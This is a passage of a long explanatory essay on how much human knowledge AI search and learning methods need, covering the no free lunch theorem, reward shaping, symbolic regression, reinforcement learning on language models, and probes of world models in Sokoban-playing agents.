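Yudkowsky's side has accepted much of the argument that intelligence can be built without a theory of it. If Anyone Builds It's *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* says that past progress in AI "hasn’t required much understanding of intelligence", because gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step, can work without anyone understanding intelligence, as natural selection did. It adds that understanding "may or may not be helpful in practice".

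This is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, since he never claimed that understanding was necessary, but it fits poorly with how he expected the work to go. In the dialogue that opens the 2008 essay, a man asks Yudkowsky whether he is using neural networks, and he answers "I think emphatically not". Neural networks are what worked, and they didn't need a computer the size of the Moon. The book's website now says that attempts to understand intelligence ran into years of dead ends and stagnation, while people who "grow" AIs made progress. Yudkowsky could still reply that a real theory would have made everything easier, as chemistry did for the alchemists' work. Nobody can check this, because nobody has the theory, but working without one has so far achieved much more than he led his readers to expect.

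The commenters' point about a mass of details has held up fairly well, at least for individual systems. The website says there may be no complete and short description of how a large language model works, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be in a thousand places inside it. But it treats whether people can understand intelligence as a separate question. People know what fire is, even though nobody may ever be able to predict which splinter of a burning log will become the first ember to float off. Similarly, an account of a particular system could be hopelessly long even if a compact theory of the problem exists.

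If Anyone Builds It also argues that such a theory exists. The same brains that chipped handaxes went on to design nuclear reactors, so some regularity must work across all these tasks. This is decent evidence that a regularity exists, but weaker evidence that it is short enough for a person to grasp, which was the commenters' question. Sutton would presumably say that only the method for finding the rest is simple. The website also mentions some progress, such as mathematical accounts of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

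The claim about bad habits is hard to test. Some people still treat their own ignorance as a property of intelligence, but many who train neural networks also work hard to find out what is inside them, and they now have working systems to study.

The claim about prediction has held up best, and the successful systems don't undermine it. Tesauro tested TD-Gammon by having it play, and NASA's engineers measured their antenna before launch. Neither needed to predict the result from a theory, because a lost game of backgammon does no harm and an antenna behaves in orbit much as it does in a test chamber. A more general system will face situations that nobody has tested, and some of its failures may be irreversible. For such a system, Yudkowsky's demand for grounds to expect a good outcome is still reasonable, and a high score on past trials only partly meets it.

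## How much human knowledge goes in before the search starts?

The designers of TD-Gammon, the ST5 antenna and the Deep Q-Network all supplied some knowledge in advance. A mathematical result from the 1990s helps explain why a search needs such knowledge and how little may be enough.

### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A problem is a function that assigns a score to every candidate, and a search method is any rule that picks the next candidate based on the candidates already tried and their scores. The proof covers finite sets of candidates and scores, which are all a digital computer can handle, and it does not count repeat trials of the same candidate.

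The smallest interesting case has two candidates, A and B, and two possible scores, 0 and 1. This gives four functions, and a search can start with either candidate:

| Score of A | Score of B | Trials to find a 1, starting with A | Trials to find a 1, starting with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | never |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Searching in either order finds a 1 on the first trial for two of the functions, on the second trial for one, and never for the last. The first score doesn't help predict the second either. Whether A scores 0 or 1, two functions remain possible, and B scores 1 in one of them.

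The same thing happens with any number of candidates. Averaged over all functions, the scores already seen carry no information about the others, so a program that always moves towards lower scores will find a high one as quickly as a program that climbs. The genetic algorithm made progress on the box with six switches because the meter counted the switches that were on, so children of high-scoring parents tended to score well too. If someone rewired the box to give each of the 64 settings a random reading, good parents would be no more likely than bad ones to have good children, and the algorithm would do no better than trying settings at random.

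Any method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search, on average, on the rest. Wolpert and Macready represent the method and the mix of problems it faces as two arrows. How well the method performs depends on how closely the arrows line up.

The theorem doesn't rule out successful search without human knowledge, because real problems aren't drawn evenly from all possible functions, as Wolpert and Macready acknowledge. Nearly all of those functions are as patternless as the rewired box, and nobody wants to optimise them. In most practical problems, similar candidates get similar scores, so a method can make progress by making small changes to good candidates.

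Wolpert and Macready add that knowing a problem has structure is no reason to prefer one method to another. Somebody has to know what the structure is and choose a method that suits it. They are right that people need this knowledge to justify expecting success, but a method can also suit a problem by luck, or because researchers tried several and kept the one that worked. Tesauro's training method suited backgammon before anyone could explain why. So a search can succeed only if its method suits the problem, but nobody has to understand why it does.

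### Where designers put their knowledge

The *representation* of candidates determines what a search can find. In the grid example, a policy was a list with one move for each cell, so whoever chose that encoding had already assumed that the best move depends only on the agent's current cell. The representation also determines which candidates are neighbours, and so what counts as a small change.

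If the search runs in a simulator, the simulator can easily contain more theory than all the other knowledge people put in, as it did for the ST5 antenna.

The other two places are the *evaluator* and the *starting point*. They look quite different, but in one well-studied case they are interchangeable.

When rewards are as sparse as in Montezuma's Revenge, a designer who knows roughly where to go can add small ones along the way. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. It is risky, because an agent may learn to go round in circles collecting the small rewards and never reach the goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe way to do it in 1999, which Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, summarises. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent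 moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount from Q-learning. With no discounting (γ = 1), an agent that walks through states with potentials 0, 3 and 5 and then returns to the start earns extra rewards of 3, 2 and −5. These add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. Over a whole run, the potentials of the states in between cancel in the same way, even with discounting. If all end states have potential zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent did. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

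Wiewiora then compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the extra rewards. The other starts with each entry in its table raised by the potential of that entry's state. Wiewiora proved that the same experience changes both tables by the same amounts. The earlier Q-learning example had an old estimate of 2, a reward of 1, a best next estimate of 5, a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. Suppose the current state has potential 4 and the next has potential 6. The extra reward is 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, so the first agent computes a difference of 1 + 1.4 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 4.9. The second agent's table holds 6 and 11 instead of 2 and 5, so it computes 1 + 0.9 × 11 − 6 = 4.9. With a step size of 0.5, both raise their estimate by half of that. The two agents also rank the actions in a state identically, because the potential is the same for every action there.

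Both agents have the same hint, but checking only the reward function would miss it in the second agent, whose reward function contains no human knowledge. A claim that a system learned "from reward alone" therefore means little unless its designers also say where it started.

The hint can greatly change how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when an agent has to find a goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the time needed to reach it even once grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates and a deterministic environment, the time grows only polynomially. A badly chosen potential can slow learning just as much, so the agent may run out of time before it learns the optimal policy that the theorem preserves.

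### Natural laws from motion data

The most famous claim that a search used no human knowledge comes from *symbolic regression*, which is evolutionary search over equations. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of an equation and the computer fits the numbers in it, but in symbolic regression the computer searches for the form as well.

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, used motion tracking to record apparatus from undergraduate physics courses: masses and springs on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the motion can be chaotic. Their program built random equations from arithmetic operations, sines, cosines, constants and the measured variables, then mutated and recombined the best ones. It produced several known laws, including Hamiltonians, which here express a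 system's total energy, and Lagrangians, which are typically kinetic minus potential energy and determine how the system moves. On 32 processor cores, this took a few minutes for the simplest system and 30 hours for the double pendulum. Schmidt and Lipson reported that the program found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

Schmidt and Lipson reported several ways in which their own choices affected the results. When they supplied only the pendulum's position, the program found the equation of a circle. When they added velocities, it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found equations of motion. When they removed sine and cosine from the building blocks, it approximated the pendulum's energy law with powers of the angle. Given only data from fast, chaotic swings, it found conservation of angular momentum, which is only approximately true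 there. It found the exact energy law after they added data from slow swings. They limited equations to 128 elements so that people could read them, which they estimate still left about 10¹⁰⁸ possibilities. Each search produced a list of about ten equations, and they picked one by hand.

These are fairly mild forms of help. The serious dispute is about the evaluator. Schmidt and Lipson scored an equation by whether it predicted how pairs of variables change relative to each other. They couldn't simply reward expressions that stay constant, because infinitely many expressions, such as sin²x + cos²x, are trivially constant.

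Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, showed that the published formula for systems with more than two variables can't do this. Let m be the measured change in one variable, x, per unit change in another, y. Let a and b be the slopes of a candidate equation with respect to x and y. The formula calculates the equation's prediction as

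(b + a × m) / (a + b / m)

and compares the result with m. But this expression always equals m. If m is 2 and the slopes are 3 and 5, it gives 11 / 5.5 = 2, and any other slopes give 2 as well, unless the denominator is zero. The measured answer goes into the calculation and comes straight out again, so every equation gets a perfect score. Schmidt and Lipson had checked their formula on the double pendulum's Hamiltonian and found that it worked, but Hillar and Sommer point out that any function would have passed. They also ran it on Schmidt and Lipson's own data for an oscillating mass, and the scores were flat, as predicted.

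The program did find the right equations, so it presumably used some other formula. Hillar and Sommer think it compared the ratio b/a directly with the measured ratio, up to a choice of sign. If x is a position and y the corresponding velocity, one sign gives a condition that follows from Hamilton's equations of motion:

a × velocity + b × acceleration = 0

The opposite sign gives Newton's second law if the kinetic energy has a simple form. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the evaluator contained laws of physics and that the claim of no prior knowledge "appears to be false".

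They are right about the claim, though one sign is much easier to defend than the other. For a single pendulum, the condition above is just the chain rule from calculus applied to a quantity that never changes. Someone who had never heard of Hamilton could write it down if they thought to look for conserved quantities. The opposite sign selects Lagrangians, which generally change as the system moves, and it's difficult to see why anyone would look for them without already knowing some mechanics.

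Hillar and Sommer had circulated an earlier version of their criticism, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), which drew a rebuttal, and *Science* rejected their technical comment. The 2023 review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* still repeats the original description of Schmidt and Lipson's algorithm as working without prior knowledge of physics.

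Much of the original result still stands. The program found the form of the equations and their constants from noisy measurements, and nobody had given it the double pendulum's Hamiltonian. Hillar and Sommer tried the formula they think Schmidt and Lipson actually used, and it picked out the correct law for the oscillator. They would go further and build Hamilton's equations explicitly into the score, which identifies the Hamiltonian uniquely. On this reading, people supplied a description of what a law of mechanics looks like, and the search found which law a given device obeys.

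Knowledge of this kind often improves the search. Schmidt and Lipson cut the double pendulum's search from 30–40 hours to 7–8 by starting it with terms from the laws of simpler systems. A later program, AI Feynman, also checked units and looked for symmetries, as physicists do. According to *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023), AI Feynman recovered all 100 laws in a test set based on Richard Feynman's lectures, while Eureqa, the software that grew out of Schmidt and Lipson's work, recovered 71. AI Hilbert goes further. Its users enter the background theory as axioms, and it looks for formulas that follow from the axioms and also fit the data.

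Researchers still often claim that their systems can discover physical laws without being taught any physics. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system rediscovered Newton's second law, energy conservation and the law of gravitation from noisy data, without prior physical knowledge. The researchers gave it a set of mechanics experiments, the objects involved, their coordinates over time, and a formal language for defining new concepts. The system had to come up with the concepts of mass and energy itself, which is impressive. But somebody had already divided the world into suitable objects and chosen experiments in which simple laws hold.

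Researchers have also begun to give this work to AI agents. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) covers both the rediscovery of a known result and new amplitudes for water waves. An agent built on a language model was trained on a large part of the physics literature, so its makers can hardly claim it starts with no knowledge of physics.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

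A language model starts as a *base model*, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further, and to teach it reasoning, they used to start with examples of worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that was trained without this step because the team suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

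The team gave the base model questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and it wrote 16 answers to each. Fixed rules rewarded a correct final answer and the required layout. The training program then turned each reward into an *advantage*, which is the reward minus the average for the group of 16, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring layout, if four answers are correct and score 1 while the other twelve score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program makes the model more likely to produce the answers with positive advantages and less likely to produce the rest, and it limits the size of each update.

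Over 10,400 such steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the team took a vote among several answers. The model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

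DeepSeek calls this "pure reinforcement learning", in the sense that nobody wrote out solutions for the model to copy at this stage. The team still supplied the questions, a way to check the answers, and a prompt asking for the reasoning before the answer. Most of the knowledge was already in the base model. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, their correctness scores all equal the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from correctness. A base model that solves a question 1% of the time gets at least one correct answer in 16 about 15% of the time, but one that solves it once in a million attempts almost never does.

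Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this kind of training gives a model any ability that its base model lacks. They used a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. An invented example with two problems shows why k matters:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
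|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models do far better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models can solve more problems if they get enough attempts. The pattern appeared in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, coding and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong AIME results, were nearly 30% ahead of their base models with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

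AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model with many attempts may guess one by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems from a school-level set and for five of six from the AIME, though the AIME sample is small. The coding results are better evidence, because it's very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

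In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. The researchers noticed that this model often reasons by writing computer code, and that it did so more after training, whatever the reward. They suspect that the limit on the size of training updates happens to favour whatever the model already tends to do. Random and incorrect rewards often failed to improve other families of models, such as Meta's Llama, so the result is better evidence about Qwen than about reinforcement learning, but it is a good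 reason to distrust any training method tested only on Qwen.

Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of tasks. They reported in *ProRL* that it beat its base model even at large k, including on some tasks where the base model failed however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for curricula, which match the difficulty of the training problems to the learner. This fits how advantages are calculated. If a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves, training on easier problems can help it start to solve harder ones, which it can then learn from too.

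By 2026 the dispute had narrowed but not ended. The results of Yue and colleagues make it likely that ordinary training of this type mostly increases the frequency of good answers that the base model could already produce. They did not claim that this limit was permanent, and they named longer training and interaction with an environment as possible ways past it. In principle, a long search can get past it. None of the four random strings in the box example had all its switches on, but repeated selection and variation can still produce one that does, because each generation starts from better strings than the last. Researchers have to measure whether a particular training run does the same for a language model, and Yue and colleagues found that the range of solvable problems often shrank as training went on.

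DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a poor example of learning without human knowledge because it began with a model trained on human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. This is true even if the defenders of longer training are right.

### Language models that write the variations

A language model also brings human knowledge into a program search when it generates the variations. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) shows how much of a standard evolutionary algorithm such a model can replace. The task is to fit a given number of circles, of any sizes, into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The website Packomania lists the best known solutions.

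In each round, the language model Claude Fable 5.1 received the best program so far, a scoreboard and the last 12 ideas with their results, and wrote a complete new program. A separate checker verified the packings, and the new program replaced the old one only if the total score rose. The search used no population and no database of earlier programs. It took about eight hours on a home computer and cost $27.72 in model fees. It set new records for 10 of the 12 numbers of circles that Sander tried, beating the old records by 2.4% to 5.4%.

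Sander's results are weaker evidence for search than they sound. The simple program Sander started with beat all ten records before the language model changed anything. That program accounts for roughly three quarters of the total improvement, and the later rounds added about 1% to the combined score. The old records for these sizes were probably weak.

In later rounds, the model suggested starting from a hexagonal pattern and using *basin hopping*, which means repeatedly disturbing a good solution and improving it again. Basin hopping has been a standard technique since the 1990s and was surely in the model's training data, so Sander can't be quite right that the model put such ideas together from the problem description and the scoreboard alone. Random changes to the program's text would almost never have produced basin hopping. People can also add knowledge through the prompt, and expert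 hints have improved AlphaEvolve's results.

The model's contribution varies with the problem. When Sander tried the approach on mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers, 75% of attempts to generate code failed.

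## Do model-free agents learn a model of their world?

An agent that can predict the effects of its moves will usually choose better ones, so training for reward alone could give a model-free agent a world model that nobody designed. Some researchers have looked for such models inside trained agents, and others have tried to prove that an agent with certain abilities must have one.

### Two meanings of "world model"

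Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state, which is weaker than a model that predicts what actions will do. For example, a network that receives only a list of moves in the board game Othello may have internal activations that show where all the pieces are.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out criteria for the weaker kind. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network receives camera images. The network contains a world model if some simple function of its activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could itself work out the position, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. The model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can get the position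 directly from the camera image.

Li and colleagues don't think correct behaviour is enough to show that a program has a model of a game. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has one.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually look for a representation with a *linear probe*. They run the network on many examples, record its activations, and label each example with the fact of interest. The probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies each activation by the corresponding weight, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total.

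Suppose a network stores two numbers, 3 and 1, for one square of a game board. A probe predicts whether a box will move up from that square by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. The weights are 1 and −1 for "up" and −1 and 2 for "never", so the totals are 3 − 1 = 2 for "up" and −3 + 2 = −1 for "never". The probe outputs "up" because that total is higher.

If the probe is right on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers *intervene* by changing the activations and watching what the system does. They can use the probe's weights to choose the change. Adding the weights for "never" to the activations above gives 2 and 3, and the totals become −1 for "up" and 4 for "never". If the network uses this information, it should now act as though no box will move up from there.

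### A Sokoban agent that makes plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both methods to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a type of recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its three layers each store 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers in three rounds, called ticks. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million transitions (single steps in the game) without an explicit model of Sokoban. Agents of this type already behaved as if they planned. They did better than MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches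 with a learned model, and they solved more puzzles when they had extra time. But a set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that a Sokoban player would store its plan square by square, and trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

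- From which direction will the agent next step onto it, if ever?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it, if ever?

The smallest probes took as input only the 32 numbers for the square in question. With five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), that makes 160 weights, too few to memorise much. The training data came from 3,000 episodes and the test data from another 1,000. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than baseline probes trained on the raw board, so the network had computed information about the future that a linear function can't easily get from the board. By the criterion of Li and colleagues, the network had learned this information.

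When the researchers drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network first marked an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the obvious route was blocked. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are only suggestive, since a person chose and interpreted them.

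In a more systematic test, the researchers forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks to run while the board stayed the same. During these ticks, the plan that the probes read from the network came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. The researchers also saved a copy of the network every million transitions for the first 50 million. Copies in which the probes worked better tended to gain more from the five idle steps, so the stored plans and the ability to use extra time developed together.

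For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent itself in one set of levels and for a box in the other. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by reflecting and rotating the board, for 200 per type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction where the long route begins. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random weights of similar size.

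| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes varied a great deal for the agent's own path, where the results look most impressive. In layer 3 they averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of the five must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it. Random probes rarely sent a box the long way round in layer 3, so the 80.6% result for boxes there is better evidence that the agent follows the plan. The box result in layer 1 is the weakest of the six.

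The network's design probably made this plan easier to learn and to find. A DRC keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so its designers had already chosen a representation that suits grid puzzles. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

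### How the network builds a plan

Probes show where a plan is but reveal little about how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism by studying the weights of another DRC, trained on 10 × 10 boards.

They found that they could read the plan without probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers per square, one for each of its *channels*. A channel can be pictured as a grid of brightnesses laid over the board. Many channels stand for a direction. If a channel for "right" is bright on a square, a box that reaches it will go right. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, the researchers classed 59 as *path channels*, which hold the routes of boxes or the agent. Another 16 held things like the immediate next move and the positions of the targets, and the researchers couldn't interpret the remaining 21.

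To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%. They also tried to change the agent's next move by editing channels directly. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probes for box movement. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and using the probes worked in 20.7%. They think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which is a general danger with probes.

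The plan grows through *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how the numbers for one square depend on its neighbours. If the "right" channel is bright on one square, an extension kernel brightens it on the next square to the right. The kernel therefore contains a small piece of knowledge about the environment, namely that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Other kernels work backwards from the targets, and others let a path turn a corner. The weights for turning are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

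Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels that extend a path also carry these values back along it, erasing its last few steps so that an alternative can emerge. The researchers describe this as a form of backtracking. When a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other, and soon only the more strongly activated one remains. When the researchers removed the kernels responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed strongly activated.

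The resulting account allows some surprising predictions. The network doesn't appear to store a lower value for a longer path, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for each step in Sokoban. The agent prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target in fewer ticks and so win the competition between paths. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They also multiplied the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4, which keeps long paths stable, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level. Someone who had only watched the agent play would have had no reason to scale those weights by that amount.

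Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism wasn't an accident of a single training run. They claim only to have found components of a transition model. The kernels contain the rules for moving in each direction and for stopping at walls, but nobody has shown that the network contains a complete simulator of Sokoban.

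### A proof that general agents contain a model

Experiments like these have to be redone for every new agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question for a whole class of agents, whatever their design or training. They present their result as an answer to Brooks's claim that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a model because the world is its own best model.

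The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent can see the state and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions deterministically to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to a room and then pressing a button, and it can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* n of a goal is the largest number of steps in any of its alternatives. The agent also has a failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, if a perfect agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

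Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and observe its choices can estimate the probability P of every transition in the environment, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. The error satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With a failure rate of 0.1, the bound works out as follows:

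| True probability P | Depth of goals n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.015 |

At depth 11, an agent's choices might only show that an event with a true probability of 0.5 has a probability between about 0.26 and 0.74. At depth 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value. In the last row, where the probability P is 0.01, the possible error is larger than P itself. An estimate of zero would be within the bound, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to have learned that the event can happen at all. Reducing the error to a tenth of P takes goals of depth about 223 if P is 0.5, but about 22,000 if P is 0.01. Agents can therefore be very capable in the theorem's sense and still have a poor model of rare events, which may be the ones their owners care about most.

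### The either-or questions behind the proof

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and watching which it goes for. Suppose a robot can restart a faulty machine, and each attempt works with probability 0.35. An examiner who doesn't know this number gives the robot the following goal, for some number k:

*Either raise your left arm first, and then have at most k of your next 20 restarts succeed, or raise your right arm first, and then have more than k succeed.*

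The robot can't influence how many restarts succeed, so it can only bet on the more likely outcome, and its first action reveals the bet. If k is 6, the chance of at most six successes is about 42%, so a perfect robot raises its right arm. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 60%, so it raises its left. By trying different values of k, the examiner finds that the robot switches arms between 6 and 7 out of 20, which suggests a probability of roughly 0.30 to 0.35. Deeper goals allow more restarts and give a finer estimate.

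The same method doesn't work on short-sighted agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer may be unable to recover any information about the transition probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind. Roughly, the agent only has to know which action is best, and that action may be the same whether it works 1% or 99% of the time.

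The researchers also ran an experiment on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents broke the theorem's assumption, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the rate the theorem would predict as the agents managed deeper goals. This was a very small world, but the result suggests that the strict requirement to succeed at every goal mainly makes the proof easier, and that the method can work without it.

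### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to cover both, as long as the failure rate is below one half. An agent that fails half the time could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and its answers would then reveal nothing about the world.

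Randomness in the agent's choices makes the estimates worse. In the earlier robot example with k = 6, the wrong bet succeeds 42% of the time and the right one 58%. At a failure rate of 0.2, a robot that always makes the same choice must choose correctly, because 42% is less than 0.8 × 58%. A robot that varies its choice could make the wrong bet about 70% of the time and still succeed often enough. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the new bound is about 0.12, up from 0.075. Cifuentes also shows that an examiner needs only goals that offer two sequences to choose from, a much smaller family than the original proof assumed the agent had mastered.

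Oddly, the result for agents that can't see everything holds even when all states look identical, so even a completely blind agent would have to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the environment's real states, not the agent's observations, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals concerned only observations, a blind agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying world. For the goals in this proof, the best policy is to make the first choice carefully and then move at random, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. In Cifuentes's view, the agent only has to understand how to calculate which bet is more likely to win. He adds that a time penalty might make the result false.

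### Having a model and using it

The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent can't reach a certain level of ability at many long goals without having the information in a model of its world. It doesn't imply that anyone has to build the model in or train it separately. If model-free training produces such an agent, it has also produced the model, and the Sokoban results suggest that this can happen. The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that there is "no model-free path to general agents" and that this removes a key reason for using model-free methods. Their better argument for explicit models is practical, since agents with such models often need less experience and are easier to inspect.

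The theorem doesn't cover most of the agents discussed so far, because it applies only to agents that can be given arbitrary new goals. The agent that learns the grid of 25 cells by Q-learning, TD-Gammon and the Sokoban agent each have one goal and no way to receive another. The theorem and the Sokoban experiments therefore support each other less than they seem to. The theorem doesn't describe what happens inside an agent, and the experiments, which did examine this, used agents with only one goal.

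Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy encodes a model, which the agent might not use to plan. For example, a robot could have a list of answers to the examiner's questions that someone else worked out in advance. It would raise the correct arm every time, and the examiner could recover the probability of a successful restart from its answers, but the robot would only be looking up "left" or "right" in its list. The list needn't be long, because the proof requires only about n goals for each transition. Richens and colleagues would count this robot as containing a world model, but Li and colleagues presumably would not, for the same reason that they reject the table for tic-tac-toe.

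The better definition depends on what someone wants to know. The theorem helps answer how much information training has to supply, since the robot's list had to come from somewhere. Predicting how an agent will behave under changed conditions requires knowing what it computes. Interventions provide much better evidence of that, but researchers have done them on only a few small agents.

### Systems that succeed without an accurate model

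The best-known evidence against learned world models comes from a different kind of system, a transformer trained to predict the orbits of planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained this 109-million-parameter model on 10 million sequences of positions simulated with Newton's laws. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it hadn't seen before, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

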